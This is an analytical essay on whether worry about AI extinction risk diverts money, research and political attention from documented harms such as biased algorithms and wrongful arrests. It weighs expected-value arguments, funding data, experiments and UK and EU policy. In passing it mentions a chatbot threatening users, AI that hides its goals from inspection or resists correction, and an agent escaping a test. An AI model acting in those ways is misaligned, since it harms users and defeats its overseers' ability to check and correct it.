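Most attempts to set priorities based on the argument use expected value, the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport, a critic of the extinction debate, traces this reasoning to online subcultures of the early 2000s, whose members argued that even a very rare event can justify large spending now if it would be bad enough.

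The probability has to come from somewhere. In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio suggests building it from four smaller estimates:

- A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B is the chance that, if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C is the chance that, if so, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
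- D is the chance that existing defenses will protect humanity even then.

The overall risk is A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). If A is 50 percent, B and C are 20 percent each and D is 95 percent, the overall risk is 0.9 percent. Lowering D to 80 percent raises the risk to 3.6 percent. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how much of the disagreement between Bengio and someone who trusts society's defenses could be about D alone.

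If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, then with eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, which is more than almost any documented harm could cause. A funder also needs to know how much the research would reduce that risk.

In this hypothetical example, the same budget could instead fix a known fault in a widely used product, which would certainly save 1,000 lives. The table compares the two options.

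| Effect of the research on the 1 percent risk | Expected lives saved | Better use of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of it | 8,000,000 | Research |
| Removes a thousandth | 80,000 | Research |
| Removes one part in 80,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Removes a millionth | 80 | The known fault |
| Has no effect | 0 | The known fault |
| Increases it by a thousandth | −80,000 | The known fault |

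The research is expected to save more lives than the repair even if it removes only a tiny share of the risk, which is why people who reason this way find the case so strong. However, the repair's results can be counted, while nobody can measure whether a research project has removed a thousandth of an extinction risk or a millionth. The research ranks above the repair in the first case and below it in the second. If the repair would save 100,000 lives instead of 1,000, the research would have to remove at least one part in 800 of the risk to match it.

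The last row describes a real possibility. In the 2024 essay, Bengio favors international cooperation on safety research "especially if that research in itself does not increase capabilities", which implies that some safety research does increase them. Making a model easier to direct also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue may fund a more dangerous model.

The neglect argument matters most here because it gives reason to expect a project to rank near the top of the table. The first serious work on a problem is more likely to remove a noticeable share of it than the ten-thousandth paper is.

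### Muggers and infinite costs

Critics suspect that extinction arguments have the same flaw as the reasoning in a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that the possible rewards of heaven make it rational to bet on God. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks someone for their wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance of getting it is worth more, on paper, than the wallet. If following a method of deciding leads people to hand over their wallets, something is wrong with the method.

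Price accepts that the worry is reasonable, since a principle that takes every tiny probability seriously could forbid almost anything. But he argues that this worry doesn't apply to AI, because people in the field suggest probabilities that are "very far from tiny". Bengio makes a similar argument and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm.

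If the 5 percent is anywhere near right, the reply answers someone who says the danger is too improbable to consider, but it only partly answers the table. Even when a risk is large, a single project may have only a minute chance of making the difference, and a funder who pays for it on those grounds looks like the victim with the wallet. One answer is to judge the field as a whole, as people do with voting, where one ballot hardly ever decides an election but a million often do. That seems right for governments setting a budget, but it gives less guidance to a single scientist choosing a subject.

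Joelle Pineau, who helped lead AI research at Meta, made a related objection in 2023. She said that once someone treats one outcome as infinitely bad, rational discussion of the others is over. This follows arithmetically, because any chance of an infinite loss, however small, is an infinite expected loss, and no documented harm could outweigh it. Nor could anyone compare two plans for preventing extinction. If one plan left a 1 percent chance of extinction and the other left a 0.001 percent chance, the expected loss would be infinite under both.

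Bengio answers that "we do not need to take the losses to infinity". Eight billion deaths is a finite loss, and the table shows that a smaller harm can outweigh it. Pineau's objection still applies to public warnings that mention extinction without estimating the probability or size of any harm, because listeners cannot weigh such a warning and may let it outrank everything else.

### Refusing to add people up

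Someone who starts from human rights may reject the table altogether. A government that wrongly denies a family its benefits owes that family a remedy, even if the money saved more lives elsewhere in expectation. Even Bengio, in the FAQ, calls weighing risks a "repugnant harm calculation", but he insists that the size of the possible harm has to count.

One reply does not depend on adding up harms across people. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, each living person faces a one-in-100 chance of being killed and could object to that on their own behalf, as a pedestrian can object to a drunk driver who happens to miss. So a rights advocate has reason to take a risk of that size seriously. But the same method supports research on the risk less strongly. A project that removes a thousandth of the risk improves each person's chance of survival by one in 100,000. That gives each person a weak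 claim compared with that of a parent who cannot buy food because of a faulty formula, although the table ranked the same project far ahead.

The refusal also applies more strongly to some people than to others. Ministries and companies must fulfil their duties to the people their systems affect, however likely an AI takeover is. A computer scientist who studies loss of control instead of biased hiring software violates nobody's rights. Rights are therefore a strong reason for lawmakers not to make documented victims wait, but a much weaker reason to tell scientists what to study.

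### Danger within a lifetime

Critics often assume that the whole case depends on longtermism. A writer in Fast Company Middle East describes the longtermist view that future lives matter as much as present ones, and objects that it lets exceedingly unlikely extinction risks take precedence over more probable harms. The table shows how counting enough future people could put such risks ahead of almost any present harm. Suppose 80 trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. Counting them multiplies the value of preventing extinction by about 10,000. Research that removes only a millionth of the risk would then save some 800,000 expected lives instead of 80, enough to outweigh the certain repair.

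For many who fear AI, the case doesn't depend on those people, because they expect the danger to reach people now alive. In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio was 95 percent confident that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he had known the arguments about AI safety for some time but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who "might not have a life in 10, 20 years". Christiano gave an estimate for an even shorter period. Speaking as a private citizen, he told an interviewer in November 2026 that the chance of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His figure can't go straight into the table because a takeover need not kill everyone, but it does concern people now alive.

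The case is easier to accept if it leaves out the far future, but it is also easier to refute. A longtermist can prioritize a danger that is centuries away. Someone who counts only people alive today has reason to prioritize it only if it is fairly likely to occur within those people's lifetimes and research would reduce it by more than a trivial amount. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions will have decades to adapt, much of the urgency disappears.

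## Positions that reject the choice

Many people think nobody should have to choose between addressing documented harms and preventing catastrophic risks, but they disagree about why. Some believe that both have the same causes, and others believe that small harms can build up into a catastrophe. A third group thinks that people who prioritize one or the other could support the same laws without settling their argument.

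### The same causes

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it. When critics called it a distraction, Brauner and Chan replied that present harms and extinction risk share root causes.

One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Brauner and Chan's example is a health care algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending to measure it. Racism had led to less spending on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. They expect the same pressure to push companies to hand more and more decisions to machines.

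The first cause fits fewer cases than Brauner and Chan suggest. Jordan's Takaful formula worked roughly as its designers intended, and people object to what they intended. Robert Williams went to jail largely because the police skipped basic checks. Harms that share a cause may also need different remedies. Once someone had noticed the flaw in the health care algorithm, its developers could look for a better measure of illness, but a system that hid its goals might pass every inspection. Weak accountability is a stronger link between present and future harms, because one law can make a company responsible for many kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction.

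### Small harms that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is an abrupt event caused by extremely advanced AI, such as a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it might once have survived causes permanent collapse. Greenhouse gases do harm in a similar way, through the total of many emissions that each matter little.

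Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilization survives all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

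One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but most of the societies it hit recovered, whereas an accumulative catastrophe requires a collapse from which nobody recovers. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for warning signs, but leaves the simulations and measurement methods to later research. The paper therefore describes a possible route to catastrophe without estimating how likely it is.

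*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued earlier that AI's documented effects on power and information can act as existential risk factors. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and means something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, such as a war between great powers. Fear of losing an AI race, for instance, might lead governments to build autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. This claim is easier to defend than Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that AI harms could accumulate until civilization collapses, because it requires only that AI make a nuclear war or a pandemic somewhat more likely or harder to handle.

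Both arguments give people who fear extinction a reason to care about some present harms, but not all. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A single wrongful arrest, like that of Williams in Detroit, probably weakens no critical system, so a funder interested only in how harms accumulate would ignore it. Human rights groups would say that the police wronged Williams whether or not his arrest adds to existential risk.

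### What "near-term" and "long-term" hide

Academics were trying to end this dispute well before 2023. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them through their shared interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it is a mistake to treat near- and long-term issues as disconnected.

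Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, which they said mix up four separate questions:

- Capabilities: is the concern about today's AI or about much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: will the effects come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem?
- Extremity: how large might the harm be?

Whether an AI problem is a present harm or a future risk is a matter of degree. An algorithm already in use, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect problems like this, which combine current technology with distant effects, because they fit neither label.

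The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about whether work on the problem today was important and feasible.

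In these terms, Frederike Kaltheuner seems to have objected to low certainty, not to distant effects. Separating the questions does not settle the dispute, because someone who looks mainly for certainty will still rank the same research project differently from someone who looks mainly at the size of the possible harm.

### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reason

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People adopt a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. This suits problems that need action now but involve disputes nobody can settle soon. Stix and Maas say it made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

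Stix and Maas propose four areas where people focused on current AI harms and people focused on future risks could support the same policies for different reasons: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and protection of citizens against hidden manipulation. One person might support a law against manipulation because it exploits consumers today, and another because a future government could use it to make its own values permanent. Stix and Maas also argue that experts have historically achieved more when united. Scientists who opposed missile defenses agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to influence policy.

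Military AI is the best test so far of cooperation between groups focused on known harms and groups focused on future risks. Human Rights Watch has long campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Stix and Maas name the Future of Life Institute among the groups that have worked on the issue. These groups have cooperated, but governments have still not agreed to a treaty.

Stix and Maas admit that such an agreement can break down when circumstances change. It can also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy, or settle on a phrase like "responsible AI development" that is too vague to commit anyone to anything. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher have also called for cooperation despite disagreement, and want people to assess particular risks separately from the politics around them.

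### AlgorithmWatch's doubts

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* why AlgorithmWatch objects to the focus on superintelligence, even though the organization does not dismiss long-term risks. They complain that much of the debate treats superintelligence as inevitable and covers only how to give it the right values, when societies could also decide what kinds of AI they want. They also distrust the probabilities used in the debate. Repeated tosses can check the chance that a coin lands heads, but a figure for human-level AI by 2030 comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. Multiplying that figure by an enormous number of future people produces a result that looks measured but is still based on a guess.

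Loi and colleagues accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but they argue that longtermism prevents this in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other." In their view, a longtermist will cooperate only until the two goals conflict. This is a fair criticism of strict longtermists, and it applies less strongly to anyone who ranks problems by expected deaths.

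AlgorithmWatch's alternative starts from rights and includes safeguards for an uncertain future. Loi and colleagues add their own version of the accumulative argument, in which rights violations weaken democracy and countries then fail to cooperate against existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misalignment. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but acknowledge that this suspicion needs empirical research.

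### What safety researchers study

If most AI safety research were already about present systems, the two communities would have less to argue about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, investigated this by reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, completing the search on November 1, 2023, and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened the resulting 2,783 candidates by title and abstract, then by full text.

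They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system makes mistakes when its data are messy or unusual. Lack of monitoring was second, and includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The least common was undesirable behavior, which covers agents that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test ways to reduce a risk, and a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction.

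The result depends partly on the search method. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search probably found many researchers who would not describe themselves as part of AI safety. It also left out most preprints and online forums such as LessWrong, where people who fear an AI takeover often publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions.

Silva and Oduro (2026) used a much narrower definition of safety in *Whose Safety?* and still found little research on catastrophe. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. After moving ordinary robustness work to a separate category, they counted 2,182 safety papers, of which only 28 were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. That count understates the interest in future systems, since another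 113 papers were about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors.

However, the rest of the research is not mainly about documented harms either. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Among the ethics papers, 78 percent mentioned such harm. Most safety papers measure how models behave in tests and are not about extinction or people like Robert Williams.

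### How rarely the two groups write together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the two fields are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5 percent matched keywords from both fields. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Since the groups are of similar size, choosing co-authors without regard to field would have given about 50 percent.

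The divide is probably shallower than this suggests, because 51 percent of those authors had published in both fields. Roytburg and Miller's percentages fit together exactly if they counted only two groups, so they seem to have excluded these mixed authors or assigned each to a side. Either choice would hide some of the people who connect the communities.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics researchers depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appear on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. But when Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

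The study does not test whether working apart causes harm, but Silva and Oduro give an example of how it could. Several papers have found that filters for toxic language, and the training that makes models behave as developers want, can harm speakers of African American English. A team that measured only toxicity would call such a filter a success. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that a model passes only if its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them and it treats different groups fairly.

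### Five measures compared

The case for pursuing both concerns is strongest if the same laws would help with each. The table compares five common proposals.

| Measure | Present harms it could reach | Future risks it could reach | Which side it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Biased or inaccurate systems | Dangerous abilities, systems that evade control | Depends on what auditors test |
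| Incident reporting | Wrongful arrests, refused benefits, harmful chatbot conversations | Near misses, such as an agent escaping a test | Depends on what people must report |
| Liability | Injuries to people who can sue | Disasters that leave someone to sue and a company able to pay | Present harms |
| Training data documentation | Privacy violations, biased data | Models trained on hazardous material, such as details of pathogens | Present harms |
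| Thresholds based on computing power | Faults in the largest chatbots | Dangerous abilities in the largest models | Future risks |

Audits have the best claim to address both known harms and future risks. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a system that copies itself without permission. The Edinburgh Futures Institute credits interdisciplinary teams in "responsible AI" with developing many auditing methods. One law could authorize both kinds of audit, but auditors' time is limited. Suppose an agency has 1,000 working days a year, and that testing a leading model for dangerous abilities takes 200 days and checking a benefits system takes 20. The agency could test five models, check 50 benefits systems, or test two models and check 30 benefits systems.

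For incident reporting, Kasirzadeh wants a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, where people can report mistakes more freely because the reports stay private. That would suit engineers whose agent almost escaped a test, but a man arrested because of a false match needs to know about it, so a single confidentiality rule would not work for both. Public documentation of training data raises a similar problem. It would help parents find photos of their children, but it could also direct someone to dangerous material.

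Thresholds based on computing power are the most one-sided. Brauner and Chan want governments to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what, which would help governments find the companies training the largest models. That monitoring would miss a simple formula like Takaful's. Companies' own safety frameworks have a similar gap. Silva and Oduro report that most set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions, so a company could cover both kinds of harm.

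### What "do both" leaves undecided

Skeptics can support all five measures and still object that "do both" leaves open how to divide limited money, expertise and time. Few officials know enough about AI to write rules for it, and a committee that spends its spring on licensing advanced models has less time for benefits algorithms. Even Kasirzadeh's plan calls for two kinds of oversight. Decisive risks would need central control, like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks would need many regulators who share data, as financial regulators do. Kasirzadeh calls these complementary, but a government would have to staff both.

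Brauner and Chan want companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on safety, transparency and the study of social effects, so neither community's funding would have to come from the other's. Their proposal would not give legislators more time, though, or quickly produce trained inspectors.

The skeptics' objection that future risks take attention from present harms also applies among the present harms themselves. A hearing on facial recognition uses time that could have gone to chatbots, yet nobody concludes that lawmakers must drop one of them. Lawmakers divide their time, and people who want both present harms and future risks on the agenda can ask for the same, but they should say how much each deserves. Brauner and Chan give no proportions, and neither does Kasirzadeh. Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but did not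 say how to divide that third.

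## Does concern about future risk draw effort away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that concern about future risks already takes money and time away from present harms. If it does, the question of how to divide those resources is more pressing. People could check this causal claim, but in 2023 most of those who argued about it simply asserted an answer.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by David Thorstad and the remarks at RightsCon. It has two premises:

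1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their bills at AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harm AI does today.

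For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that extinction talk was the cause. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT produced both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they are far from the only people in it. Industries had power over policy long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and companies in many industries lobby to regulate themselves.

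They find little sign that companies steer discussion toward the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

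Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can bring attention to others. They accept that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Overall, they find the argument largely unsupported.

They are right that the critics have shown very little about causes. But President Trump revoked one of their main examples, Biden's order, in January 2025. Their reconstruction also includes claims that critics don't need to prove. A critic can drop the claims about hype and executives and say only that a legislature has limited time. Richards and colleagues made roughly this point in their Noema essay, writing that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, though they worried more about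 neglect of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics than of other harms from AI. This simpler version needs no theory about what companies want. Such a theory is harder to defend because Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention.

Whether concern about future risk draws effort away from present harms depends on what it displaces. Time spent on extinction risk might otherwise have gone to facial recognition, or to an unrelated issue such as farm subsidies. Concern about extinction might also attract people who then ask about facial recognition.

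### What the public worries about

The best experiments on the question concern public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three of them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance, and recruited different participants for each: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

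Some participants saw no headlines. The others read five, each with a few opening lines, all on one theme: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across themes. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

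Regardless of what they had read, people in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if "existential" is taken literally. Perhaps people who rate a harm like mass unemployment near the top of a ten-point scale have little room left to rate human extinction higher.

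The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings, compared with people who saw no headlines. The adjusted P is roughly the chance of seeing a change this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

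| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
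| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are above zero, though only one clearly so. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the only result that points toward distraction. The third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random, did not reproduce the fall. This is a good reason to give the fall less weight, but not to dismiss it, because the third experiment had no British participants and so could not show whether the effect was real among them. The article's title makes a somewhat stronger claim than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

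The experiments provide less evidence about institutions than about individuals. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could call both serious without choosing between them, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to leave something out. The headlines also took only a few minutes to read. By 2024 everyone in the study, including those who saw no headlines, had lived through a year of news about extinction, so the study compared people who had probably heard a good deal about it with people who had just heard a little more.

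### Searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues base part of their verdict on Erich Grunewald's 2023 analysis. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to those who focus on present harms. He used Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after accounting for interest in AI generally.

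Most of the effects were close to zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. By Grunewald's margins of error, the only other effects distinguishable from zero were a small fall in searches for "AI ethics" and a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender.

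This is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because searches clearly rose only for two critics, whom reporters often quoted in stories about extinction, and clearly fell for two subjects. Someone who looks up Bender after reading such a story has not necessarily learned anything about present harms, such as those caused by benefits formulas. On the other hand, Grunewald points out that most searches for copyright are unrelated to AI. Searches for algorithmic bias also rose slightly, though within the margin of error.

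A more basic weakness is that the model assumes only general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and the other topics at the same time. A new product or a well-publicized lawsuit could easily drive both. As Grunewald says, the result is weak evidence.

He also looked at grants, where any distraction should be easier to see. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Both groups were getting more per year than before. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so a change of mood in the spring might not have affected grants by August.

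Three years later both sides have far more money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

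The nearest counterpart on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford and MacArthur. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced the coalition that October. The foundations promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving's August commitments alone would equal three and a half years of that funding.

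The two sums are not quite comparable. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, labor and security, which cover much more than documented harm. Much of the money will also come through members' own grants, some of which they may have made anyway. The shared fund is much smaller. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes its first round, which gave $8 million to chosen organizations and set aside $10 million for an open call. The AI Now Institute received $500,000 of the $8 million, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Neither of the two sums includes spending by governments, universities or companies.

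Even so, the gap is wide enough to matter, though its bearing on the distraction argument depends on what "distraction" means. If it means that groups working on present harms have less money than they used to, the figures are evidence against it. If it means that they have a smaller share of the total, critics are probably right, since one funder's spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years. But their share could shrink without anyone diverting money. Coefficient Giving's donors came to AI through effective altruism, and it is hard to believe that they would otherwise have paid for lawsuits over facial recognition. AI safety more plausibly draws effort away indirectly, because a field with ten times the money can hire more of the young researchers who might have gone into either field and can put more people in front of legislators.

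### The British summit and what Britain paid for

Critics complain of distraction most often when they talk about government. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and the speculative risks that officials discuss. The team, mostly from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the harms and risks they found into 14 categories. They then contrasted this evidence with the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, which in their view put catastrophic and existential risks first.

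Their review shows that research on harms such as discrimination and privacy violations is plentiful, as do counts of what safety and ethics researchers publish. They do not measure the other side of the gap, which is how much time or text governments gave to each kind of risk. They only describe how officials framed the issue and cite scholars who share their concern.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four main topics on the summit's agenda: misuse of AI, mainly by people outside governments; unexpected new abilities; "rogue AI"; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, including bias, lost jobs and disinformation. Present harms therefore made up about a quarter of the list, which is a rough measure of the attention they received. British officials said they had deliberately chosen a narrow subject because existing forums either dealt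 mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted of rich countries. They named the Hiroshima process as one of those forums, so they saw it quite differently from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues.

A narrow agenda is defensible for a two-day meeting, since conferences usually limit their topics, but it also affected who got to speak. Most of the civil society groups that came to London for the meeting were not invited to it, so they met at the British Library. In a speech at the American embassy on the first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked about an older person who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?"

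In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that fears of existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". After hearing 41 witnesses, the committee thought it almost certain that no such risk would occur within three years and highly likely that none would within ten.

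According to the committee, the government planned to give its new AI Safety Institute about £400 million by the end of the decade, including £35.5 million in 2023–24. To show that the government's work was still balanced, the committee pointed to several other programs. The institute's 2023–24 budget was almost 90 times the size of one of these, a £400,000 competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

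The regulators who would have to deal with ordinary harms had fewer resources. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had no specialists in AI governance, no data scientists and too little money to pursue legal remedies. In March 2023 the government had promised central teams to help the country's 90 or so regulators with AI. In November, the month of the summit, regulators told the committee they did not know what had happened to those teams, which turned out to have 23 staff. The committee said the slow pace "reflects prioritisation choices".

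This is the strongest evidence for distraction that I know of, because it concerns one government, in one year, with a limited supply of officials who understood AI. But the evidence has limits. The institute's original remit included bias, so some of the £400 million might have gone to present harms. Most of its first-year budget was for capital spending, which a small competition doesn't need. The government also funded university research and other programs, and its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that only the public rhetoric had changed. No one showed that the equality commission would have had its data scientists if the Prime Minister had never mentioned losing control of AI, and regulators can be short of money for many reasons.

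The committee only partly agreed with the skeptics. Its main complaint was that Britain had missed commercial opportunities by focusing on safety. It also distinguished existential risk from catastrophes that might kill more than 1,000 people in Britain, and said it could not rule out such a catastrophe within three years. It wanted the institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how one might happen and what the warning signs would be.

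### What the laws cover

If concern about extinction had taken over lawmaking, the laws of the period should be mostly about extinction. The two best-known examples are not.

The European Union's AI Act is mainly a law about present uses. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Among other things, the Act bans social scoring and the bulk scraping of faces from the internet, and it sets strict rules for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a public benefit or asylum. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, which require the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale accidents and loss of control. These additions did not replace the rules on present uses. The gaps that rights groups complain about most, such as the exceptions for police, exist largely because national governments wanted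 to keep those powers.

The timing fits the critics' case a little better. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits by up to 16 months. But its reasons were unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, not a wish to focus on superintelligence.

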